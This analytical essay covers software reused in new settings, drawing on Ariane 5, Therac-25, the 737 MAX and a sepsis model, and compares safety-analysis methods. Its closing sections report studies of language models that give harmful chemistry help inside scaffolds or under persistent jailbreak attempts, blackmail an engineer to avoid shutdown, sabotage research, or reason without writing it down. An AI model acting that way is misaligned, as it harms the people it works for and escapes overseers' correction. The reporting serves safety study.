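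Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, but they stand by their main conclusion. They argue that with millions of tests, the main doubts become whether the simulation is faithful and whether the method for judging each result can be trusted. So when a program with very demanding reliability requirements moves to a new use, its record may not have established the required reliability even in its old use.

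### Therac-25: a fault that blew fuses

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. AECL had reused software from its earlier machines, in which the computer mainly added convenience to hardware that could work without it. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and left out some of the hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from firing when the settings are wrong.

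The machine could treat patients with electrons directly or fire a far more intense electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the correction, and the machine then fired the intense beam with no target in the way. Two patients died after this happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986.

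The previous model, the Therac-20, contained the same error. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. At a University of Chicago teaching centre, a Therac-20 repeatedly blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it, then stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the centre experimented with the machine and traced the blown fuses to the error. Students made more mistakes than experienced operators and corrected them in more unusual ways, so they triggered the error more often.

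The older machines had a safeguard other than the software to stop a wrongly set beam, and the Therac-25 did not. AECL's engineers knew that they had removed interlocks, but apparently did not know that the interlocks had been hiding a software error. They could have found out by asking hospitals how often the old machines shut down unexpectedly, and why. The company's quality assurance manager did not know that the Therac-25 used some Therac-20 routines, and believed that the programs for the two machines had developed separately from a common base.

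The error was in the code, so this was a component failure and not an interaction accident. Leveson and Turner considered coding errors unusual among computer-related accidents, most of which they attributed to flawed requirements. The Therac-25 is still a good test of the argument from past use, because the Therac-20's record had made the software look safer than it was. The lack of injuries showed that the whole machine, including its interlocks, was safe, but not that the program was safe on its own.

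### MCAS: two sensors on the tanker, one on the airliner

MCAS is software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. If the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to argue to regulators that the system's successful performance on a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker, was sufficient evidence for its use on the 737 MAX.

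The two versions of MCAS shared a name and a purpose, but the tanker's compared readings from two sensors and had less power to move the nose. A pilot could also interrupt it by pulling back on the control column. The 737 MAX version acted on one sensor at a time, could activate repeatedly, and kept working when the pilot pulled back. During the MAX's development, Boeing also raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

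In October 2018 in Indonesia, and again in March 2019 in Ethiopia, a sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle soon after take-off. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the fleet.

One false reading could make the system move the stabilizer unopposed on the airliner, but not on the tanker. Boeing's engineers were in the best position to notice this because the company had designed both versions. Regulators could have asked for a comparison, but they depended heavily on Boeing for the details. The pilots had little chance of noticing the difference, since Boeing had not told them about the key differences and the original flight manual did not explain the system.

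The argument from past use was weak here even apart from whether the two uses were similar. The software had changed, so the second premise was false. The KC-46's record was also short. US regulators certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, but the Air Force did not receive its first KC-46 until January 2019, so the tanker's record at certification came from test flights. Even 1,000 flights without a failure would not have ruled out a failure rate of 0.3% per flight, which no airline could accept.

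The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are only partly an example of loss without component failure. A sensor gave false data in both, and investigators of the Indonesian crash found that a replacement sensor had been miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. MCAS responded to the false data as Boeing had designed it to.

### Hakuto-R: a correct reading that looked like a fault

No part seems to have broken in the loss of Hakuto-R Mission 1, a Moon lander operated by the Japanese company ispace. During its descent in April 2023, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. The sensor correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude, but the software classified the sensor as faulty because the reading differed greatly from the software's own estimate.

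From then on, the lander stopped using the sensor and relied on its estimated altitude. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It continued to descend slowly under power, waiting for touchdown, until it ran out of fuel and fell.

The designers had included the rule to protect the lander from a broken altitude sensor, a reasonable precaution like the Mars Polar Lander's check for a sensor stuck on. The rule worked only if the ground along the flight path never rose or fell so abruptly that a true reading looked false. A month after the loss, ispace said it had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. It had simulated the landing many times, but the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new approach.

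The company could have discovered the problem, because it had chosen the new site itself and orbiting spacecraft had already mapped the Moon's surface in enough detail to show a 3-kilometre drop. Someone had to compare the changes in ground height along the new route with the largest jump the software would accept. That would have required both the people who chose the site and the people who knew the software's limit.

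The lander had never flown before, so its software had a record only in design reviews and simulations. The case is better evidence about changing a planned use after checking it than about relying on years of service. Both depend on the assumption that the new use is similar enough to the old one. ispace made a smaller change than Boeing or AECL, since it kept the same spacecraft and software and changed only the landing site on the Moon.

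### The case for reuse

A team that decides against reusing a program usually has to write a new one, and new code has new errors. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (Prause, Gerlich and Gerlich, 2024) cites an estimate that even a very good development process leaves about one defect per 10,000 lines. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had roughly 500,000 lines of flight software. Rewriting that much code with such a process would leave about 50 defects. It would also cost around $275 million, at the paper's figure of $550 a line for new software on uncrewed spacecraft.

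Long use does reduce the number of faults in a program if somebody corrects the ones that appear. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.08% after they had removed six.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, explains why this works. A fault that triggers often will probably show itself early, and somebody will fix it. A fault that triggers very rarely may survive, but it adds little to the failure rate. If a fault triggers with probability λ on each use, the chance that it survives *T* uses and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. This chance is greatest when λ is 1/(T + 1), and it is always below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For a program that started with *N* faults, the probability of failure on the next use is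 therefore

P(failure) < N / (eT)

A program that began with 50 faults and has been used 10,000 times will fail on fewer than 0.2% of later uses, provided engineers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure and introduce no new ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that these assumptions are optimistic for some large systems, where a correction eventually becomes as likely to make the software worse as better.

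Comparisons of reused and new code also favour reuse. Richard Selby's 2005 study of 25 NASA software systems found that modules reused without changes had the fewest faults per line, while faults in modules reused with major revisions took the most effort to correct. This supports keeping working code intact when the new use is similar. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar uses, because the systems all supported spacecraft operations from the ground, and programmers presumably reused modules they expected to fit.

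Bishop's formula also holds only while the operating profile stays stable. Years of corrections remove the faults that the old use triggers. The remaining faults are mostly ones it triggers rarely or never, but a new use may trigger one of them every day. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

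Vendors may also knowingly leave a fault in place. Leveson and Weiss quote an engineer on the GPS project who found that vendors sometimes classed an error as having "no impact" on the current user and did not correct it. The error then passed into later products, where it might affect other users.

Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that extensive use makes reused software safer, and they suggest that rewriting it from scratch with a clean, simple design may be safer in many cases. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25* (2017) that overconfidence in reuse is still rampant and that some government standards encourage it. She is right that a good record cannot establish safety in a new system. But rewriting discards fixes for known faults and any safeguards that nobody remembers, as the supplier of the UK's flight-plan software discovered. When the new use is close to the old one, keeping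 the code and testing the differences seems the better default.

Such uses may be less common than they seem. According to Leveson and Weiss, a well-known reuse project at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center reused about 70% of its modules in the next mission. The share then fell so quickly that the project never recovered the extra cost of making the modules reusable. Organizations usually build a new system because they want it to do something different.

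The value of a past record depends on how evenly the old use exercised the program, as well as how long it lasted. Bishop describes a small program with two branches of equal length. If 99% of past runs went down one branch and a new use splits its runs equally between the two, the bound on the failure probability rises about 17-fold. If past runs were split equally, a new use that sends 99% of its runs down one branch does not raise the bound. A few thousand runs in varied conditions can therefore be better evidence about a new use than many more runs in nearly identical conditions.

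## How engineers check software before reusing it

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board made 14 recommendations and wanted the project to carry out most of them before the next flight. The table lists those most relevant to reused software, using the Board's numbering. The last two columns give the author's judgement of whether each recommendation would have caught the problems behind the two losses, and what engineers would have needed to know.

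| Recommendation | Ariane 5 | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off alignment after lift-off, and run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it (R1) | Yes, if engineers knew that alignment had no use after lift-off | Probably, if they had applied it to reading the leg sensors above 40 metres |
| Test the complete system in a closed loop before any mission, with realistic data and as much real equipment as feasible (R2) | Yes, if they had the Ariane 5 trajectory | Yes, with real legs, correct wiring and a run that continued below 40 metres |
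| Review the software in each item of equipment and state every restriction on its use (R4) | Yes, if somebody had worked out the limit on horizontal velocity | Only if somebody knew that an opening leg could signal contact |
| Find the implicit assumptions in the flight software and verify the range of every variable (R5) | Yes, if they had the trajectory and knew that alignment continued in flight | Only if somebody knew about the false signals |
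| Put trajectory data in specifications and test requirements (R10) | Probably, because it would have led to a test on that trajectory | No |

Checking the range of every variable would have led the Ariane engineers to BH, the value that grew too large. The same check would have found nothing on Mars Polar Lander, because the variable that stored the false landing signal could only be TRUE or FALSE, and both were valid. The error was in treating TRUE as proof that the lander was on the ground.

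The first recommendation required the least knowledge, because engineers could have applied it to the lander without knowing about the false signals. But reviewers might well have accepted the project's reason for reading the sensors early, which was to keep the processor's load constant.

Cost is the usual objection to testing with real equipment. The Board thought that putting the real SRIs on a turntable for the simulated flights would be "quite expensive", but that generating all their sensor signals electronically would be cheaper. Either test would have run the SRI's complete software. A simulator sends only the signals its programmers expect, so Mars Polar Lander would have needed a test with a real leg to produce a false signal they did not know about.

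The Board also asked for reviewers from outside the project, and wanted reviews to examine the substance of each argument instead of checking that someone had done a verification. JPL's panel of experts could hardly have examined the touchdown software this way without the leg test results.

### Recording the reasons for a design

Leveson and Weiss argue that engineers usually try to reuse the wrong thing. Writing code is a small part of the cost of control software, so they would reuse the specification, change it to suit the new system and then produce new code from it. They ask for the specification to contain four kinds of information:

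- the reasons for each design decision
- the assumptions about the surroundings in which the software will work
- links from each system requirement through the design to the code, and back
- the original hazard analysis

An engineer on the project that put aircraft GPS receivers into spacecraft found that the documents explained how the software worked but often not why. They gave equations without their derivations. The derivations had once been in memos and letters, but the companies had lost these as staff left and offices were cleared out.

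If engineers had recorded why alignment ran after lift-off on Ariane 4, the record would have included the late countdown holds, and an engineer could have seen that Ariane 5 did not need alignment to run that long. The record would have included the limit on horizontal velocity only if somebody had worked it out. On Mars Polar Lander, a link from the system requirement to the programmers' document would have shown that the document lacked a sentence about touchdown data. The programmers would also have learned about the false signals if the reason for that sentence had been recorded.

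Weiss tried the approach on SPHERES, a set of small satellites that MIT had built for experiments aboard the International Space Station. Visiting scientists were to write their own control programs for them. She produced a library of general specifications for the satellites' parts, and a computer could run these specifications as a simulation. According to one entry, two thrusters are enough to push or turn a satellite along one axis, "assuming uniform mass and inertia properties". The entry also links to the requirement behind this design. A scientist who wanted to attach a heavy camera to one side could see from the stated assumption that the thruster layout might no longer work.

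The library took about six person-weeks to build, including the simulation. The first version had one satellite and a program to slow its rotation. Adding a second satellite from the same library, with a program to match the two satellites' rotation, took less than an hour. Weiss then checked the result in simulation.

This shows that engineers can quickly recombine such specifications, but not that the specifications would expose a dangerous reuse, because the second satellite had the same design and surroundings as the first, so no old assumption had become false. The study did not include the satellites' code or a comparison group working from ordinary documents. There was also no flight experience to compare with, because the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had delayed the mission. Leveson and Weiss say the idea needs more thorough validation in realistic projects.

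Even a well-documented component needs a new hazard analysis in each system. Robyn Lutz, who counted the Voyager and Galileo errors mentioned earlier, studied software that NASA wanted to share among several space telescopes. Lutz reports in *Extending the Product Family Approach to Support Safe Reuse* that the analysis of one component, which adjusts the path of the starlight, found 14 failures that could contribute to losing a mission. Existing requirements dealt with two of them, and four led to proposals for new requirements. Seven were outside the component's control, so other software or the hardware had to prevent them. A project that reused only this component and its safety analysis would still have had to prevent those seven.

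### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers can sometimes check that two components fit together without testing every combination of their behaviors. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, and the guarantee holds as long as the assumption does. Meyer's contracts apply the same idea within a program.

Suppose that component A sends numbers to component B. A guarantees that its outputs are below 30,000, and B assumes that its inputs are below 32,767. The two are compatible because B can accept every number that A is allowed to send:

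x < 30,000 implies x < 32,767

The project now has to replace A. An engineer can compare each possible replacement with B's assumption without looking inside B.

| What the replacement guarantees | Does B's assumption follow? |
|---|---|
| Outputs below 20,000 | Yes |
| Outputs below 32,000 | Yes, but the margin falls from 2,767 to 767 |
| Outputs below 40,000 | No |
| Nothing | No |

A "no" means that nobody has shown the pair to be compatible, though B may still work. A replacement that guarantees only that its outputs stay below 40,000 might never send a value above 25,000 during tests. The pair would pass every test, but B could still fail years later if it received a larger value.

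The Ariane engineers moved the same software to a different launcher rather than replacing a component. To represent this, component A needs an assumption about the launcher, for example that it gains horizontal velocity no faster than an Ariane 4. Under that assumption, A guarantees that its outputs stay below 30,000. The assumption is false on Ariane 5, so A no longer guarantees anything, although neither component has changed. The method would have caught the problem if somebody had written down A's assumption and compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory.

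The leg sensor on Mars Polar Lander was guaranteed to signal contact whenever the magnetic field fell below a threshold. The software relied on the assumption that two such signals in a row meant the leg was on the ground. That assumption does not follow from the guarantee, and an engineer comparing the two could have seen this without knowing that the legs gave false signals when they opened. But a busy engineer might have written the guarantee as "signals contact when the leg touches the ground", and the check would then have passed.

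Control loops need extra care because the reasoning can become circular. The steering keeps the launcher on course if the SRI's data are correct, and the SRI's data are correct if the launcher stays on course. Engineers can avoid this circularity by showing that the launcher is on course and the data are correct at the start, and that if both have been true up to one moment, they are also true at the next.

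### STPA applied to one command

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) is Leveson's method for finding hazards, including those that arise when every component works. It treats accidents as control problems. A controller, which may be a program or a person, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller acts on its process model, which is its current set of assumptions about the process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses Mars Polar Lander as an example, though it presents the probable cause of the loss as certain. The analysis below extends that example to the command "shut down descent engines".

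Engineers first define the losses and hazards. For Mars Polar Lander, the loss is the destruction of the lander. One hazard is that the engines are off while the lander is still in the air, and another is that they are on after it has landed, when their thrust could tip it over.

In the second step, engineers draw the control structure. The touchdown software is the controller, and the engines are part of the process it controls. Feedback comes from the three leg sensors and the radar. The process model consists of the stored variables, including the one that records whether a leg has touched the ground.

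In the third step, analysts ask how the command could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to consider:

| Possibility | For "shut down descent engines" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The lander is on the ground and the engines keep firing |
| The controller gives the command when it is unsafe | The lander is still in the air |
| The command comes too early or too late | It comes more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown |
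| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Not relevant if a single command stops the engines for good |

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could occur. The software might stop the engines in mid-air because its process model wrongly shows a leg on the ground. The model could be wrong because a sensor is stuck on, because something other than the ground has moved the leg, or because the software has kept an old reading. The project had protected the lander against a stuck sensor. To investigate the other two possibilities, analysts would have needed the leg test results and a close look at how the software stored its readings.

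STPA might have led them to ask for both, but it is easy to overestimate its benefit in hindsight. JPL's fault tree already included a premature touchdown signal, and the experts still had no concerns. A second method that produced the same entry would have helped only if somebody had investigated that entry more thoroughly.

For Ariane 5, the corresponding command is "swivel the nozzles". Analysts could have asked what the main computer would do if both SRIs stopped sending valid data, and whether identical software might stop both at once. They could have seen that shutting down after any exception was dangerous without knowing about BH. This could have led them to another of the Board's recommendations (R3), that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. They would still have needed the trajectory to find the overflow itself.

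### How well STPA works in comparisons

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time. They add that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA found its cause. Comparisons by other researchers are less one-sided.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis). In FMEA, analysts list the ways each part could fail and trace the effects. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups. Every group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The groups then listed safety requirements for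 the software.

| Method | Average share of requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. The shares add up to 100%, so they seem to measure each method's contribution to the combined lists, not how much of the real danger it uncovered. If all three methods had found exactly the same requirements, each would have had a 33% share. STPA took longest, but by the author's calculation it produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time.

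The experiment produced only three group results for each method. Most of the students had no background in safety analysis, and they received two hours of training in each method. Thomas describes proper STPA training as about 40 hours of practical work.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), one researcher applied STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system and another applied FMEA to it, each spending roughly the same time. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, but only 13 were the same, so each method missed at least eight that the other found. Of the hazards that only one method found, those involving interactions between components all came from STPA.

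The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both researchers missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the two analyses were independent and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be about

21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36

The two analysts found 30 different hazards between them, so about six would remain undiscovered. That estimate is probably too low, because both analysts are likely to miss the hazards that are harder to find. Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes as each other for much the same reason.

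The study can't show how many of the differences came from the methods and how many from the people using them. The researcher who used FMEA had 20 years of experience in industry, while the one who used STPA had five years in research. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts who start with the same information are unlikely to reach the same results. McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. STPA came closest overall to a benchmark list of risks, but only one analyst used each method, so the same problem applies.

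STPA's fourth step seems to depend especially on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) introduced a more formal procedure for it, partly because new users could get stuck. The evidence supports using STPA alongside an older, failure-based method, preferably with different people doing each analysis, but it does not support the claim that STPA finds everything those methods do.

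### Rules for reused software

Official rules make the organization that reuses software responsible for it, even if somebody else wrote it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches. Its *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Software and Computing System Safety* (2006) advises operators to compare the new use with the old one and identify the software's limitations. They should then analyse its hazards and test it much as they would new software. Following this advice would probably have saved Ariane 5, because its trajectory was obviously different from Ariane 4's. The guide also recommends using no more than 80% of a processor's capacity. The Ariane engineers left some conversions unprotected to stay within the same limit.

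NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, call for projects to verify and validate a reused component to the same level as a new one for its intended use. For civil aircraft, the standard DO-178C covers moving previously developed software to a different aircraft. A new safety assessment must establish how serious the software's failure would be there, which determines how rigorous its development must have been. Reassessing the severity of failure would not alone have helped Ariane 5, because losing both SRIs would have been just as serious on Ariane 4.

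ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", such as a chip or a program, before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier states its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker has to check them. This is close to assume-guarantee reasoning, and to what the Ariane Board wanted from equipment suppliers. The standard also lets a company argue that a component is "proven in use", but the company has to show that the new use is the same as the old one or very similar. The Ariane 4 record would have failed this test if engineers had counted the trajectory as part of the use, because Ariane 5 flew a different one.

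ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so the car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions. For example, a camera might work as specified but fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Under ISO 21448, engineers have to look for conditions that could trigger such problems and reduce the number of dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified. Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors had this kind of problem, and an engineer following the standard would have had to ask what besides touchdown could make them signal contact.

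### Assumptions that nobody has noticed

Engineers can declare only the assumptions they notice, and people rarely notice things that have always been true. For example, the designers of an aircraft GPS receiver had no reason to write down that a flight lasts less than a day. Lutz found that hazards often involve undocumented assumptions that only experts in the field can see. This is one reason she kept the specifications in plain English, which the experts preferred to formal notation when reviewing them.

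A structured method such as STPA can help people notice more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists undocumented operational assumptions among the things STPA can find. But analysts still have to recognize the answers to the method's questions, and they may not know what a colleague on another team has measured.

Tests with real equipment depend less on anyone having described the surroundings correctly, because the equipment responds to the actual surroundings. The testers only have to choose realistic conditions. A trial crossing with one rental car would have exposed the problem with the anti-theft device, even if nobody at the company had considered why a parked car might move.

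## What an AI model's assessment shows about its use in a different pipeline

Suppose that a developer has tested a language model at a simulated refund desk, and that it waited for a clerk's approval in 99% of the cases that required one. A travel company now wants to build the model into a pipeline that reads customers' emails, looks up their bookings and pays refunds. Somebody at the company might argue as follows:

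1. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, have not changed.
2. The developer's assessment covered the inputs, instructions and tools that the new pipeline will give the model.
3. The habit of waiting for approval belongs to the model and not to the surroundings in which the developer measured it.
4. So the model will wait for approval in the new pipeline.

This is the same as the argument from past use, except that it relies on a test result instead of a service record. Moving the Ariane software to a new launcher changed only the measurements that reached it. Moving a model to a new pipeline also changes its instructions, which partly determine what it does, so the travel company has instructions to compare as well as inputs.

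Checking the weights is the easiest part, but it takes some care because many companies have no copy of the model they use. They send requests to a provider's computers, which run whatever version the provider has assigned to the model's name. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, had to discard 2,000 answers meant to come from Google's Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. Another model in the study was labeled "mistral-large-latest", wording that does not identify a fixed version.

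### The sepsis model

A sepsis prediction model, much simpler than today's chatbots, is one of the clearer examples of a model performing disappointingly in a new setting. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's coefficients were static, so every hospital ran the same formula.

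Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), which has a simple interpretation:

AUC = P(a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it)

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where a coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital then tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 of the hospital's own patients in 2018 and 2019, and published an AUC of 0.63 in 2021.

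Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), including 843 (33%) of the stays with sepsis. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did better than chance. But staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find each case.

The researchers had changed the definition of sepsis as well as the set of hospitals, so the gap cannot be attributed to the change of hospitals alone. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US health authorities, and did not count alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than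 claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides had defined the onset differently.

The dispute over timing matters because some of the model's measured accuracy seems to have come from the doctors' own judgment. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A patient whose doctor has just ordered antibiotics is more likely than most to have sepsis, but the doctor already knows that. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it was given only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests.

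Later work separated the effect of the hospital from the effect of the definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the original model at four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The same formula's results could thus differ by 0.19 between health systems, about the same as the largest gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes an earlier comparison of nine hospitals, which found worse results where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other illness in sicker patients.

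Epic released a second version in 2022 whose weights each hospital could adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for this version, and it outperformed the original at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff at Michigan would have had to set the alert to go off at a score of 14, while those at Emory Healthcare in Georgia could have set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's alert setting along with the software could have missed many more cases than it expected.

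### One model in five scientific scaffolds

For current language models, the most direct test is to keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) did this in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, using four OpenAI models and five scaffolds that other researchers had built for work in chemistry and biology. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model, both alone and inside each scaffold. They sent each request three times and counted it as successful if at least one answer gave harmful help.

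The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold added to a model's own rate when the researchers made the requests without trying to trick the model.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

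With 50 requests, a single request accounts for two percentage points, so the small changes mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on one request when used alone and on 36 inside DrugAgent. Each request was tried three times and counted if any answer was harmful, so the share of individual answers that were harmful could be anywhere from 24% (one for each of the 36 requests) to 72% (all three).

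An assessment of GPT-5.2 alone would have predicted its behaviour well in STELLA but very badly in DrugAgent, and nothing in the assessment would have distinguished the two cases. On plain requests, the only kind the table covers, the newest model, GPT-6-Luna, showed no increase in harmful help in any scaffold, which may mean that OpenAI's later training carries over better. But when the researchers persistently tried to get around its refusals, GPT-6-Luna gave harmful help more often in all five scaffolds.

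Lee and colleagues do not know which part of a scaffold caused the changes. It could have been the instructions, added context, tools or repeated calls to the model. They used GPT-5.5 to judge the answers, and they say chemists should check whether the answers were correct.

A defender of the transfer argument could reply that the model did not change, but the company would still have to show that the new instructions and tools make no difference, whichever way "input" is defined. If "input" means everything the model receives, including the scaffold's instructions and tool descriptions, then the weights and chance fully determine the answer to a given input, and the measured habit does belong to the model. But the assessment then did not cover the new pipeline's inputs, because it contained none of the scaffold's instructions. If "input" means only the customer's or chemist's request, the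 assessment may have covered it, but the habit no longer belongs to the model alone.

### When the result carries over, and when it doesn't

Some scaffolds do make little difference. Gringras tested six models from different developers on questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals, and scored 60,112 answers. Each model answered directly and in three simple scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search of the question and a notepad.
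- **Multi-agent:** the same model, with different instructions, criticized the first answer, which the model could then revise once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the results.

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points on average. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

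The drop probably occurred because most of the questions were multiple choice and the step that split them up usually left out the answer options. The calls that did the detailed work therefore rarely received the options, though the call that made the final choice did. Mars Polar Lander's programmers had also worked from a document that left out part of the original.

Gringras also found that the form of a question mattered at least as much as most scaffolds. When the models answered the flattery questions in their own words instead of choosing an option, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was 19.6 points higher. Gringras scored the two forms by different methods, so the models' behavior may have differed by less than that. As with the sepsis model, some of what looks like a property of the model comes from how it was measured.

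The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Those two changes average to an improvement of 1 point, so a company that read only the average could expect little change even if its own model's score would shift substantially.

Lee and colleagues found much larger effects than Gringras did for two of the three scaffolds. One plausible reason is that Gringras kept the benchmark's own instructions in most calls to the model and added only simple tools, while the scientific scaffolds came with instructions written for a research assistant. Gringras acknowledges that the study did not test complete commercial systems, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was both one of the models tested and the main tool for building the tests. Excluding Claude's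 answers did not remove the map-reduce effect.

Changes far smaller than a new scaffold can also affect a model's behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Many companies give their assistants a name of their own, and few would think this could affect safety.

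### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the models' safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations without tools. That training had been enough when people mostly used Claude for chat, but in the dilemmas Claude had access to tools such as email.

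To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. Its rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses reduced it to about 1%.

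Despite those near-perfect scores, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used other methods.

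The best of those methods used examples that were very different from the test. In them, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, without using tools or acting itself. About 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of these examples worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the test's, and the resulting model also did better in the separate audit.

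Two models can therefore get the same good score even if one has learned something general and the other has learned only how to behave in a particular kind of test. The travel company can't tell from the score which kind of model it is getting, but it could ask the developer whether the training included cases like those in the assessment. If it did, the score would be weaker evidence about how the model will behave in other pipelines.

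Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts is becoming a less dependable way to tell a general disposition from a narrow habit. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and the interpretability team is putting more work into examining models' internal activity directly.

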